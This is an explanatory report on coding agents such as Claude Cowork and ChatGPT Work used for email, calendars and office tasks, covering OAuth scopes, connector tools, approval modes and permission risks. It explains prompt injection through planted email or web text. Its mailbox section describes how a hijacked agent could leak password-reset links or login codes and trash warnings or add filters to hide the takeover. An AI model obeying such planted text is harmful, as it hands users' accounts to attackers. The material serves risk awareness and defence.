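# Coding agents used for email, calendars and office work, and the risks of broad permissions

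## What a coding agent is and how it reached the office

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line, a file system and links to outside services. Software companies made the first ones to write and fix programs; the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Since early 2026 both companies have also sold the technology to people who do not program, who use it to sort email, arrange meetings, catch up on Slack (a workplace messaging service) and prepare documents.

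To do this work, the agent needs access to the accounts involved. The user usually grants access once, and the agent keeps it for later tasks, including ones that run overnight. An agent that can find an invoice in a mailbox can also find everything else there. How much harm this can cause, and how well the available safeguards limit it, depends largely on technical details that ordinary users never see.

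### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find the unpaid invoices from Harlow Ltd, list them in a spreadsheet and draft a reply to their accounts office. A program on the user's machine or a company's server passes the request to the model, along with a list of available tools. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. To search it, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its settings, such as a mail search for "Harlow invoice" since June. The program runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again on the whole text.

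On the second pass the model might make a tool call to fetch the attachments. On the third it might write a dozen lines of code to extract the amounts and due dates from the PDFs. If one PDF is a scan and the script stops, the error message is added to the text like any other result, and the model can write a different script on the next pass. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call, which the program shows to the user. A small job takes a few passes, and a large one can take hundreds.

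Commercial products build on this loop. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, starts a task by making a plan. It may then split a big job among sub-agents, which are copies of the model that each run their own loop, as Anthropic explains in *Get started with Claude Cowork*. The agent runs commands and scripts in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers and uses an app on the user's computer to reach any files it needs there. The user can follow each step and redirect the work, or close the laptop and come back later.

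A chatbot that only answers has no such loop. It would explain how to search for the Harlow invoices, and the user would do the searching. Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* contrasts a conversation that a person steers turn by turn with a job that a person delegates. The difference matters for safety because a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody follows it, whereas an agent's wrong step may already have happened by the time the user reads about it. Users may also find it harder now to tell which of the two they are using. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), a conversation in the company's apps starts as a chat and turns into agent work when the task needs code or files.

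### Why a programmer's tool suits office work

Small programs can do most of what people do at a computer by reading and changing files, running commands and calling other services over the internet. Spreadsheets, contracts and slide decks are all files, and a short script can sort six hundred downloads into dated folders. Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack accept requests from programs, so an agent can find a free hour for four colleagues by requesting their calendars and comparing them. It can also write a program to reconcile regional budgets when someone asks, so nobody has to build that feature in advance. The programmer Simon Willison called Cowork a "general agent" when it appeared (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*).

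Where a service offers no direct link, the agent can use slower methods. According to Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Cowork*, Claude tries its direct links first, then a web browser, and takes over the user's screen only as a last resort. The company gives speed and precision as the reasons for this order. Because of these fallbacks, withholding one link does not necessarily keep the agent away from the data behind it. Anthropic similarly warns that if a user requires approval for every use of one tool, Claude may get the same information through another tool without asking.

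An agent's mistakes are often harder to catch and undo in office work than in programming. When Cowork launched, critics of office AI were complaining of "workslop", output so full of mistakes that somebody else has to clean it up. Anthropic replied that software engineers already trust the same architecture with production work, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks*. This only partly answers the critics. When an agent writes software, compilers and tests show it many of its errors while it is still working, and version control lets the programmer undo a bad change. An email to the wrong client produces no error message, and the sender usually cannot get it back.

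### Basic terms

The context window is the text that a model can use at one time. In an agent, it holds the user's request, the list of tools, every tool call and every result. Anthropic gave its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model a window of a million tokens (fragments of words) in February 2026, according to its *Release notes* (2026), but months of email can fill even that. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the program replaces the older history with a summary. Anything the summary leaves out is no longer in the window.

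A connector lets an agent read from or act in an outside service such as Gmail or Slack. OpenAI calls connectors apps or plugins, while Anthropic uses "plugin" for a package that bundles connectors with other add-ons. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents call the tools of outside services. Anthropic published MCP in 2024, and OpenAI also supports it.

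A connector to email or a calendar usually relies on an OAuth grant, the consent by which a user or an administrator lets an app act in an account without the account's password. The service then issues an access token, a string of characters that the app sends with each request. Anyone who holds the token can usually use its permissions. The grant lasts until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the user closes the app.

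A skill is a reusable file of instructions, sometimes with code, that a user adds to an agent. For example, a user might add one to teach the agent how a firm lays out its expense reports. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and two months later presented them as an open standard that works across AI platforms, so people can install skills that strangers wrote.

Prompt injection is an attack in which text the agent reads makes it act for the text's author instead of its user. An attacker can do this without breaking into an account, by planting instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent reads during a legitimate task, as CBS News explained in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*. The attack is possible because the agent's loop puts the user's request and a stranger's email in the same context window, both as text.

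Least privilege is the principle of granting only the access that a task needs. OpenAI follows it in Presence, a product that gives companies an agent for one defined job, such as resolving billing issues, with only the access that job requires. The principle is harder to apply to a general office assistant, because the user has not decided in advance what tasks to give it.

### From Claude Code to ChatGPT Work

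Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 for programmers, who typed their requests into a terminal, a text-only window for running commands. Non-programmers used it too, and some who had never opened a terminal before had it organize folders, remove duplicate files and write spreadsheet formulas. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) says the company was surprised by how many such users there were. Developers began with code and soon used the tool for "almost everything else", according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the post that launched the office version. But the name and the terminal put many non-programmers off, as Nolan observed.

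OpenClaw came from outside the large AI companies. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it as open-source software in late 2025, at first under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's computer. The user connects it to a language model, chooses which files and accounts it can access, and sends it instructions through an ordinary messaging app. OpenClaw became popular very quickly in early 2026. That March, Anthropic released a feature that lets people use their phone to set Claude to work on their computer. CIO Dive counted the feature among a string of agent pilots that followed OpenClaw.

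Claude Cowork appeared on January 12, 2026. Nolan cites Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that Anthropic built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code itself. Cowork kept Claude Code's foundations but replaced the terminal with a chat window. The first version ran only on Macs, was available only to subscribers who paid $100 or $200 a month, and worked in an isolated virtual machine on the user's computer. Claude could read, edit and create files in a folder the user chose, and could use any connectors the user had already set up.

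Over the following months, Anthropic added scheduled tasks in February, let Claude operate the user's screen from March, and made Cowork generally available on April 9. The largest change came on July 7, when the company began moving sessions to its own servers so that scheduled tasks could run even with all the user's devices off. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, Claude starts at six on a Monday morning, works through email threads, call transcripts and recent news, prepares a briefing for a client meeting, and drafts the follow-up email without sending it. The same day, Anthropic extended its Microsoft 365 connector, which previously could only read and search, so that Claude can also send email and change calendars if administrators permit it.

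OpenAI took a similar route with Codex, a coding agent it launched in 2025 and gave a desktop app in February 2026. In April it added workspace agents, which teams set up by describing a workflow and then share. They run on Codex in the cloud, on a schedule or in response to requests in Slack. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), the company's sales staff use one to research new leads and draft follow-up emails in their inboxes.

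ChatGPT Work followed on July 9, 2026. It is an agent inside ChatGPT, built on Codex technology, that gathers information from connected apps and turns it into documents, spreadsheets and slides, working for hours if needed. Its scheduled tasks can start at a set time or in response to an event, such as the arrival of an email with feedback on a presentation. By then more than a million people were using Codex for work other than software, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The same day, OpenAI began merging the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app, where Chat, Work and Codex are now all available on every plan, including the free one.

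By December 2026, Anthropic had largely merged Cowork into Claude's ordinary chat. It began the rollout to Pro and Max subscribers on September 16 and made the combined version generally available to Enterprise customers on October 23. The Team plan's version is still in beta. Claude Code remained a separate product, as Wheatley (2026) noted in *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface*. Claude can also now join a video call as a visible participant and start on the resulting work while people are still talking, a beta feature that TechRadar described in *Claude can now join your weekly meeting to take notes*.

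Anthropic has also changed the default permissions. At the launch in January, it told users that Claude would ask before taking any significant action. In the combined version, it is making Auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In this mode, Claude takes many connector actions without asking the user unless an automated check flags them as risky. Enterprise customers mostly start in Manual mode, where Claude pauses for approval, though users on any plan can choose Manual. Individual subscribers, who have no IT department to set a policy, therefore get the looser setting unless they change it.

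Consumer agents that ask for much the same access arrived in the autumn. Meta released Muse on September 8, and Khaleej Times described it as modeled on OpenClaw in *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI announced Dots, always-on assistants that have their own cloud computers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026).

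## What non-programmers use coding agents for

Office workers mostly use coding agents for routine tasks alongside their main work, such as preparing status reports, trackers and slide decks, and reconciling spreadsheets. Nearly all the usage figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which hold the records and also sell the products.

### What people do with Claude Cowork

Anthropic sampled 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 11 to 31, 2026, across more than 600,000 organizations. An automated system sorted the sessions into 20 categories of work, and the company's analysts saw only the totals. The 13 categories Anthropic gave figures for cover about 96% of the sample.

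| Category | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps and infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% |
| Document processing and extraction | 4.1% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |
| Personal assistance | 3.8% |
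| Education | 2.4% |
| Meeting intelligence | 1.8% |
| Legal and compliance | 1.3% |
| Customer support | 0.8% |

The largest category includes jobs such as combining scattered updates into one report or building an onboarding checklist. It also includes most work from finance, HR and marketing departments, which have no categories of their own, so its size partly reflects how Anthropic drew up the list.

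When Anthropic announced Cowork for phones and the web in July, it wrote that more than 90% of use was not software development. That fits the table, where software development accounts for 8.7% of sessions. But the table lists DevOps and infrastructure, the work of deploying and running software, separately at another 7%. Together, the two made up almost 16% of sessions.

Anthropic capped the number of sessions it collected per hour, so busy hours are underrepresented and the sample cannot show how much people use Cowork or how fast use is growing. The labels are also somewhat unreliable. The shares shifted around May 11, apparently because Anthropic's labeling system changed rather than users' behavior, and the company used only the three weeks after the shift. The system labeled the task and not the person's job, so a software engineer who asks for a slide deck counts under content creation,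 and the data don't show how many users were programmers.

The categories do not record which accounts Claude opened, which is their main gap for judging risk. A status report built from an uploaded spreadsheet and one built from six months of email both count as business operations. The 3.8% for personal assistance and the 1.8% for meetings therefore do not measure the share of sessions that access a mailbox or a calendar.

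### How many people use Codex for office work

Codex had 1.6 million users in March 2026, according to *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026). By June 2, more than 5 million people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026). Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced 10 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). The July figure does not mean that Codex use doubled, because it includes ChatGPT Work, which did not exist in June.

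About a fifth of the June users were knowledge workers, a group that OpenAI says includes product managers, designers and researchers. Their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Another 5% or so used Codex mainly for personal projects. These shares fit OpenAI's statement in July that more than a million people used Codex for work outside software.

Many of the knowledge workers also used the agent to write software. In a given week, 72% had Codex produce documents, images or other files, 46% had it write code, and 47% had it do engineering operations. OpenAI's examples include a product manager who builds a dashboard instead of asking another team for it. Some of these people are presumably running programs they could not have written and cannot easily check.

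*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors all work for OpenAI as staff or contractors, describes how the company tells the groups apart. An automated classifier labels each request as development, other work or personal use, and each user gets the label that appeared most often over the past 30 days. In a small test on OpenAI's own staff, it classified over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of salespeople as knowledge workers. If the June report used the same method, a programmer who has Codex sort email once a week still counts as a developer, and the share of users who do some office work with it is higher than a fifth.

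According to the same paper, among people who used either ChatGPT or Codex in the four weeks before June 11, fewer than 1% of those with individual accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those in organizations. OpenAI reported that non-developer users in organizations had increased 189-fold since August 2025, though from a small base.

Later figures suggest that office use kept spreading, at least in Korea. Weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work there rose about 14-fold in the six months from March, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI* (2026). The head of OpenAI's Korean office told reporters in September that the number of users was growing most in legal work.

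Business Today's *Microsoft data shows Claude struggling to catch up with Copilot in Office* reports that fewer than a tenth as many people use Claude inside Microsoft 365 each week as use Microsoft's paid Copilot there. The figures are internal data from Microsoft, a competitor, which has not published them. An employee passed them to The Information. They cover Claude's features inside Microsoft's office programs, so they show little about how many people use Cowork.

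Even OpenAI's own figures differ on how many users run several Codex tasks at once. Its June report put the share who do so at some point in the day at roughly 50%. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, based on an advance look at the report, put it at more than 60%. Johnston and colleagues, who counted only overlaps longer than 30 seconds, found about a third over a whole week. Counts by product may soon become less useful, because OpenAI plans to merge Work into ordinary chat, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*.

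### A daily brief, step by step

Both companies recommend a morning summary of the calendar, email and messages, and Axios found that Codex users can set one up with one click. The summary is also a good example for tracing where data goes, because it draws on several accounts at once.

Suppose the user who was chasing Harlow's invoices asks Claude on Tuesday to check the week's calendar, the unread email and the Slack channel for the Harlow project. The user also wants Claude to say what needs attention, draft replies, and propose a time if anyone wants to meet. Forty emails have arrived since Monday afternoon. One is from Harlow's accounts office, which wants a half-hour call this week with the user and a colleague, Dana.

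The Gmail tool names below come from the list in Anthropic's *Gmail*. Slack documents tools that can fetch a channel's complete history or a whole thread. Cloud Wars describes how Claude's calendar connector finds times when several people are free. The order of the steps is an example, since the model chooses its tool calls as it goes.

| Step | Tool | What enters the context window | What Claude writes or sends |
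|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the week | Calendar: view events | Times, titles and attendees of the user's meetings | Nothing |
| 2. List unread email | Gmail: search_threads | The list of matching conversations | Nothing |
| 3. Open the ones that look important | Gmail: get_thread, once for each | The text of each conversation, including older messages and other people's replies | Nothing |
| 4. Catch up on the project | Slack: read channel, then read thread | Colleagues' messages in the channel | Nothing |
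| 5. Look for a meeting time | Calendar: find mutual availability | Times when the user and Dana are both free | Nothing |
| 6. Prepare replies | Gmail: create_draft, once for each | Confirmation that Gmail saved the draft | Unsent drafts, including one that offers Harlow two times on Thursday |
| 7. Report back | None | Nothing new | The brief, in the chat |

In five of the seven steps, Claude only reads. By the time it starts on the drafts, its context window may hold a dozen email conversations, a few weeks of Slack messages and the week's appointments, most of it written by people who do not know an agent is reading it. The brief might fit on one page, but everything else remains available to Claude while it writes to Harlow, including what other clients have said in confidence.

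In step 3, Claude chooses which of the forty emails to open based on what the search returned, and the user does not see that choice. If an urgent message has a dull subject line, Claude may never read it, and the brief will look just as complete without it.

Only step 6 changes anything outside the chat, and the user can delete a bad draft. The connector also includes tools named reply, forward and send_message. Anthropic added sending to the Gmail connector in August 2026, and users who want to check a message first can tell Claude not to send it automatically, according to Android Authority. The user's wording, the approval settings and the connection's permissions therefore determine whether "answer Harlow" leads to a draft or a sent email.

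Claude cannot see Harlow's calendar unless Harlow has shared it, so the draft offers the client two times to choose from. For a meeting with Dana alone, Claude could create the event directly, since the calendar connector can also create, update and delete events.

OpenAI's version of the task is very similar. In the webinar guide *Get started with ChatGPT Work* (Stegall, 2026), the agent goes through the calendar, email and Slack and writes a prioritized plan in a Google Doc. Each item links to the event, email or conversation it came from. After the user approves the message, the agent sends them a short summary in Slack. Stegall recommends opening a few of the links to confirm that the deadlines and conflicts are real. Other agents can do the same job because Google runs MCP servers that let them search mail, list events, create drafts and schedule meetings.

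### When the brief becomes a scheduled task

In Stegall's demonstration, the user makes the brief a routine by adding one sentence telling ChatGPT to run it every weekday at 7:30 in the morning. Claude similarly saves the prompt as the task's instructions and starts a new session at each set time, with the same connectors and skills as before, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. A task that needs a folder on the user's computer runs only while the computer is awake and the app is open.

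Scheduling a task changes the user's part in it, though the tool calls may be the same each morning. During the first run, the user could watch Claude work and add an instruction halfway through, as in Stegall's guide, where the user asks for the top three priorities at the top of the document. When the task runs on a schedule, Claude has usually read the mail and saved the drafts before the user looks. A weekday task also runs about 260 times a year on the same instructions. If the Harlow project ends in March and the user forgets to edit the task, Claude will still be reading the project's channel in April.

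If the user has set a tool to "Always ask", a scheduled Claude task may wait for an answer or finish without that tool. At nine o'clock, the user might find a brief with no drafts, or no brief at all. ChatGPT pauses a task when an action needs approval, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Anyone who wants a finished brief every morning therefore has a practical reason to loosen the approvals. Claude Code's scheduled jobs, called routines, show no approval prompts during a run, according to Anthropic's documentation for programmers.

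In *Set up scheduled tasks*, OpenAI suggests running a job once and correcting the result before scheduling it. The sample prompt also tells the agent to return its briefs without sending messages or changing events. This instruction is sensible, but it doesn't change the connection's permissions. If the connection allows sending, the agent can still send messages.

A ChatGPT task can also be triggered by an event rather than run at a set time. The trigger can be any new Gmail message, only those from a particular sender or with a particular subject, or a new message in a Slack channel. On paid plans, a user's event-triggered tasks can together run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. If the daily brief worked this way, ChatGPT would draft an answer to Harlow minutes after the email arrived. People outside the company would also be able to start the agent by writing to the user.

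When a user connects a bank account to ChatGPT Finances, OpenAI may automatically schedule a weekly finances update, which the user can pause or delete. Anthropic's scheduled tasks cannot use accounts linked to Claude's finance feature. Still, both companies are moving toward agents that act without a new request each time. In October, Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent.

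### What users gain and how good the work is

The obvious benefit is saved time. OpenAI cites a McKinsey study in which the average knowledge worker spent about 28% of the week on email and nearly 20% looking for internal information or for colleagues who could help. A brief that collects the day's messages in one place addresses both.

The examples OpenAI picked to promote its agents include claims of large time savings, but none comes with an error rate or a comparison group. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor in California, estimates that he saves four to five hours a week by having Codex write scripts that update his online course pages. OpenAI says its finance staff used ChatGPT Work to cut month-end closing and forecasting from days to hours. A marketing manager at the software company Zapier used ChatGPT Work to trace where sales follow-ups had broken down across thousands of leads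 a month.

Dillon and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on time savings from a field experiment that gave workers a generative AI assistant for email, meetings and writing. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary, individuals saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but there was little sign that the amount or mix of their work changed. The experiment predates Cowork and ChatGPT Work, which can do far more of a task on their own.

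People are trusting agents with bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate these times for a 0.1% sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The figures measure what people asked for, not how often Codex did it well.

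Early in 2026, Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code to update a paper on universal voting by mail that he had published five years earlier. With little prompting, it collected new data, ran the analyses, made the figures and tables, and drafted a new paper. Hall then hired a graduate student to check the work by hand. The student found that Claude Code had missed some of the data it needed and miscoded some of the rest. Hall told Axios that the agent did a lot right, "which is kind of remarkable", but that it needed close supervision by someone at PhD level.

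This is a single case, and it is old for this field. Anthropic has since released several generations of stronger models, which would probably make fewer mistakes on the same paper. But this kind of mistake also matters in office work. A finished table doesn't show that data are missing. Similarly, Stegall's links let the user verify each item in a daily brief, but they don't show emails the agent never opened. To find those, the user would have to go through the inbox, which the brief was supposed to make unnecessary.

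A quick look at the unread list every so often would catch some of these gaps and take little time, but people may not keep it up. At the September press conference, OpenAI's Korean head described a move away from heavy human review, toward trusting AI with harder tasks. A month earlier, Stegall, writing for the same company, told users that a person still needs to check the facts, calculations, sources and judgment in finished work. Checking is also tiring when several agents work at once. Quentin Rousseau, the technology chief of the software company Rootly, told Axios that he gets more done with agents but finds managing them stressful, comparing it to a gripping TV series that keeps a person up all night.

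## What a connection to email, calendar, chat or files allows

A user connects Gmail to a coding agent by signing in to Google and accepting a list of permissions. These permissions limit what the agent can do through that connection. What it does within that limit also depends on which tools its maker has built and when it must ask the user first. Users easily confuse these three controls because they appear on different screens and all look like permissions.

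### Scopes, tools and approvals

A scope is one named permission in an OAuth grant, such as reading mail or sending it. The service that holds the data enforces each scope. Nylas, which sells email software to developers, explains that Google or Microsoft will block an app with read-only access from sending email, regardless of how the app is coded.

Tools are the actions that a connector offers the model. Even if an agent has permission to send email, it cannot do so through a connector that has no tool for sending. Approval settings determine whether a tool call runs immediately or waits for the user to approve it. The agent's maker usually controls both the tools and the approval settings, although Google also builds confirmation prompts for sensitive actions into its own MCP servers.

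Suppose the user asks an agent to answer Harlow's accounts office. The outcome depends on how the three settings combine:

| Setup | Does the grant allow sending? | Is there a send tool? | Approval setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own Gmail server | Yes | No | Makes no difference | The agent can save a draft but not send it |
| Claude's Gmail connector in Manual mode | Yes | Yes | Ask first | Claude sends the reply once the user approves |
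| Claude's Gmail connector in Auto mode | Yes | Yes | Ask only if an automated check flags the action | Claude may send the reply without asking |
| Claude's Microsoft 365 connector, after an administrator revokes the sending permission | No | Yes | Always allow | Microsoft refuses the request and Claude gets an error |

Google's own Gmail server requires broader permissions than its tools use. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* calls for two scopes, one for reading mail and one named compose, which covers both drafting and sending. None of the server's nine tools sends mail, but this protects the user only as long as requests go through that server. Someone who stole the access token could send mail through Gmail's ordinary programming interface, which accepts the compose scope for sending.

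In the Microsoft case, the tools include actions that the granted permissions don't allow, and no approval setting can make up for the missing permission. Tools can also do slightly less than a scope allows. According to Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*, Claude's Outlook tools reject any message with an attachment. That limit comes from the tools, so Anthropic could lift it without asking anyone for a new permission.

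### From the consent screen to revocation

Before any user sees a consent screen, the app's developer registers with the service and declares which scopes the app will request. Google classes permission to only send mail as "sensitive" and permission to read a mailbox as "restricted", the class it reviews most strictly. A developer who stores or transmits restricted data on servers must also pass a security assessment.

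When the user clicks "Connect", the agent's app opens a Google page where the user signs in and sees the scopes the app requests. If the user accepts, Google returns a short code, which the app exchanges for an access token.

A Google access token lasts only about an hour. The app can also obtain a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens so the user doesn't have to sign in every hour. Google issues one only if the app asks for offline access during sign-in. Microsoft's version is a permission called offline_access, which Anthropic's list describes as "Maintain access to data". Because the app can renew its access, a scheduled task can read mail while the user is asleep.

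Claude's Microsoft 365 connection expires after 90 days without use. A brief that runs every weekday would never reach that limit, so the connection lasts until somebody ends it or a company rule forces a new sign-in. A rule that accepts sign-ins only from the office network blocks Claude's requests, because they come from Anthropic's servers after the user signs in. Anthropic recommends exempting its server addresses from such rules and from rules that demand frequent sign-ins. Exempting them from a frequency rule also ends the regular sign-ins that would have cut off a forgotten connection. Anthropic says companies that want to keep those sign-ins can leave the rule as it is.

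Disconnecting an app and revoking its permission are different actions. Anthropic explains the difference for a version of the Microsoft connector that government customers run on their own computers. Clicking "Disconnect" deletes the tokens stored on the device but leaves the organization's consent on record at Microsoft. If an administrator removes a permission in Claude's settings, Claude stops requesting it at the next sign-in, but Microsoft still treats it as approved until somebody revokes it there. Even after an administrator ends a user's sessions, access may continue until the current token expires. Gmail users can disconnect in Claude or delete the connection in their Google account settings.

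None of these steps deletes the data the agent has already read. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, the company keeps retrieved data with the chat that used it, and the user has to delete the chat to delete the data.

### Delegated access and administrator consent

Most personal connectors use delegated access, which means the agent acts as the user and can reach only what the user can reach. For example, the Microsoft permission Files.Read.All lets Claude read every file the signed-in user can open, not every file in the company. Delegation makes the connector's access narrower than its list of permissions suggests. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) remarked that the list looks very extensive at first glance.

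Many employees can open far more files than they look at. A salary spreadsheet that someone in payroll shared with the whole company by mistake may go unnoticed for years because nobody searches for it. The Microsoft 365 connector searches everything the user can open in SharePoint, the company's shared document store, and administrators cannot restrict the search to particular sites. An agent looking for last year's budget could therefore find the salary spreadsheet without anyone having changed a permission. The connector also covers Teams chats, meeting transcripts and any shared mailboxes the user can open.

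Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, lets colleagues give Claude tasks in a Slack channel. Its shared Google connector uses one Google account for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Connect Google Drive, Calendar, and Gmail*, anyone in a channel where the connector is on can ask Claude to read whatever that account can see. If the head of IT sets it up with their own work account, an intern in the channel could ask what is in the head of IT's inbox. Anthropic therefore recommends creating a new account with no access, then sharing with it only the folders and calendars Claude needs. Administrators can't choose scopes in the setup form, and by default the first connection works in every channel as soon as they save it.

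For Microsoft work accounts, a senior administrator has to approve the Claude connector before anyone in the organization can use it. According to Anthropic, the administrator's screen lists read permissions and write permissions such as Mail.Send, and accepting approves the whole list for every user. Employees who connect later just sign in, without seeing the list.

According to Anthropic, administrators can later limit which employees may connect, or revoke single permissions, such as Mail.Read to block email or Chat.Read to block Teams. However, a routine repair can restore the revoked permissions. When Anthropic added a permission that lets Claude list a user's teams, some Teams tools stopped working in organizations that had consented earlier. To fix the error, an administrator has to consent again, which grants all the current permissions, including any write permissions the administrator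 had revoked. Anthropic tells administrators to revoke those again.

### What each permission permits

The Gmail descriptions below come from Google's developer guide, and the Calendar descriptions come from Google's equivalent list. The Microsoft rows follow Anthropic's account of the permissions its connector requests. The Slack rows give the general difference between Slack's two main kinds of token.

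| Service | Scope or token | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the body of a message |
| Gmail | gmail.readonly | Read all messages and settings |
| Gmail | gmail.send | Send mail, without reading any |
| Gmail | gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail |
| Gmail | gmail.modify | Read, write and send mail, but not delete it permanently without going through the trash |
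| Gmail | gmail.settings.basic | Change settings and filters |
| Gmail | Full access | Read, write, send and permanently delete all mail |
| Google Calendar | calendar.events.freebusy | See when people are free, on calendars the user can access |
| Google Calendar | calendar.events.readonly | View events on all the user's calendars |
| Google Calendar | calendar.events | View and edit events on all the user's calendars |
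| Google Calendar | calendar | View, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access |
| Slack | User token | Act as the person who approved the app, including in private channels and direct messages if the scopes cover them |
| Slack | Bot token | Act as the app's own bot account, which normally reads only channels it has joined |
| Microsoft 365 | Mail.ReadBasic | See sender, subject and date |
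| Microsoft 365 | Mail.Read | Read messages |
| Microsoft 365 | Mail.ReadWrite | Create, change and delete drafts; move and label messages |
| Microsoft 365 | Mail.Send | Send and forward mail |
| Microsoft 365 | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Manage inbox rules, categories and automatic replies |
| Microsoft 365 | Calendars.Read | Read events |
| Microsoft 365 | Calendars.ReadWrite | Create, change, delete and respond to events |

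An agent that can save drafts in Gmail also has permission to send them. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the tool that creates a draft needs the compose scope, the modify scope or full access, and all three also permit sending. Microsoft separates the two permissions, so an administrator can let Claude write drafts in Outlook and still have Microsoft block it from sending email.

An app needs full access to delete Gmail messages immediately and permanently, and Google tells developers not to request full access for any other purpose. But an agent with the modify scope can move messages to the trash, and Gmail permanently deletes them after 30 days unless someone notices and restores them.

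Calendar permissions also let an agent contact people. When Claude creates or changes an event in Microsoft 365, the attendees automatically get an invitation or an update. An agent without the Mail.Send permission could still send text to an outsider in a meeting invitation. Sharing a document, which Claude's Google Drive connector also allows, can have a similar effect.

### Permissions that grow after consent

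A user consents to a connection once, but the agent's maker can keep adding tools. Anthropic's *Claude for Gmail* (2025) described a connector that could search, read and draft email and manage the inbox. Google's consent screen already listed permission to send email. Fyxer, which sells an email assistant, explained that Anthropic had not switched on sending, so Claude never used that permission.

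In August 2026, Anthropic enabled Claude to send, reply to and forward email on paid plans. The consent screen had always covered sending, so Anthropic probably didn't need to ask existing users for consent again. Someone who had connected Gmail in the spring so that Claude could find old messages now had an agent that could also email their clients.

The headline of TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* warned that Claude could send email without asking for permission. This was misleading at the time because Claude asked by default, and an older version of Anthropic's help page listed no exceptions. The current version limits that default to use "outside Auto mode". An organization can require approval even in Auto mode, but otherwise the user depends on an automated check, which Anthropic warns can miss risky actions. Auto mode is becoming the default for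 many users, so the headline now describes their settings fairly well. They can set the send tool to "Always ask" where that option exists, but this helps only if they read what they approve.

Claude can now also open attachments of up to about 12 MB. According to the older help page, it could previously see only information about them, such as their names. In many mailboxes, the attachments include contracts, payslips and scans of passports. Another Anthropic guide still describes the Gmail connector as read-only, so users who check what they have agreed to may find outdated information.

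According to Anthropic's published list, the connector now has 24 tools, 18 of which change something. These can send and forward messages, move them to the trash, mark them as spam and create filters, but none can delete mail permanently. The list can change, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't control which tools other companies' connectors offer and cannot verify that those tools won't change.

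Microsoft's system of administrator consent gives companies more control over such changes. When Anthropic added tools for sending email and changing calendars in July 2026, it announced that an administrator had to approve the new permissions and then enable the tools. Even so, the defaults can change later. Many organizations that connected before November 9 still have some write tools blocked by default, and their members must confirm every use of 11 tools, including those that send email and change events.

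Anthropic plans to lift both limits on or after December 9, 2026. The blocked tools will then turn on, with approval required, unless an administrator has set them to "Blocked". Administrators will also be able to let members run the 11 tools without confirming each use. A company that has approved the write permissions will therefore have more tools switched on than before if it does nothing.

### Why a mailbox is worth more than its contents

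Most websites treat control of an email address as proof of identity. An attacker who wants to take over a user's account at an online shop can enter the user's address on the shop's "forgot password" page. The shop then emails the user a link that lets whoever opens it choose a new password. If the user's agent can read the mailbox, an attacker who gets the agent to pass on the link can take over the account without knowing the password to the shop or the mailbox.

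Many services also email one-time login codes, and the same method works for those. The agent needs only permission to read, but the attacker also needs a way to get the code out, such as a sent email, a shared file or a web request. A read-only grant is therefore safer only if those routes are closed too. Even the metadata scope, which hides the body of a message, may not be enough, because some services put the code in the subject line, which the agent can still read.

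Codes sent by email usually expire within minutes, so an agent that prepares a brief once a day would often find them too late. An agent that starts whenever a new email arrives is much more exposed, because it can read a code before it expires. Accounts that also require an authenticator app or a passkey do not depend on email alone, although some still let people who lose their phone regain access by email.

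An agent that can change the mailbox could also hide evidence of a password change. Most services send a warning after a password change, and the agent could move it to the trash. It could also create a filter that trashes every later message from the same service. The filter would stay in place after the user disconnected the agent, because Gmail stores it in the mailbox's settings.

### Access without scopes

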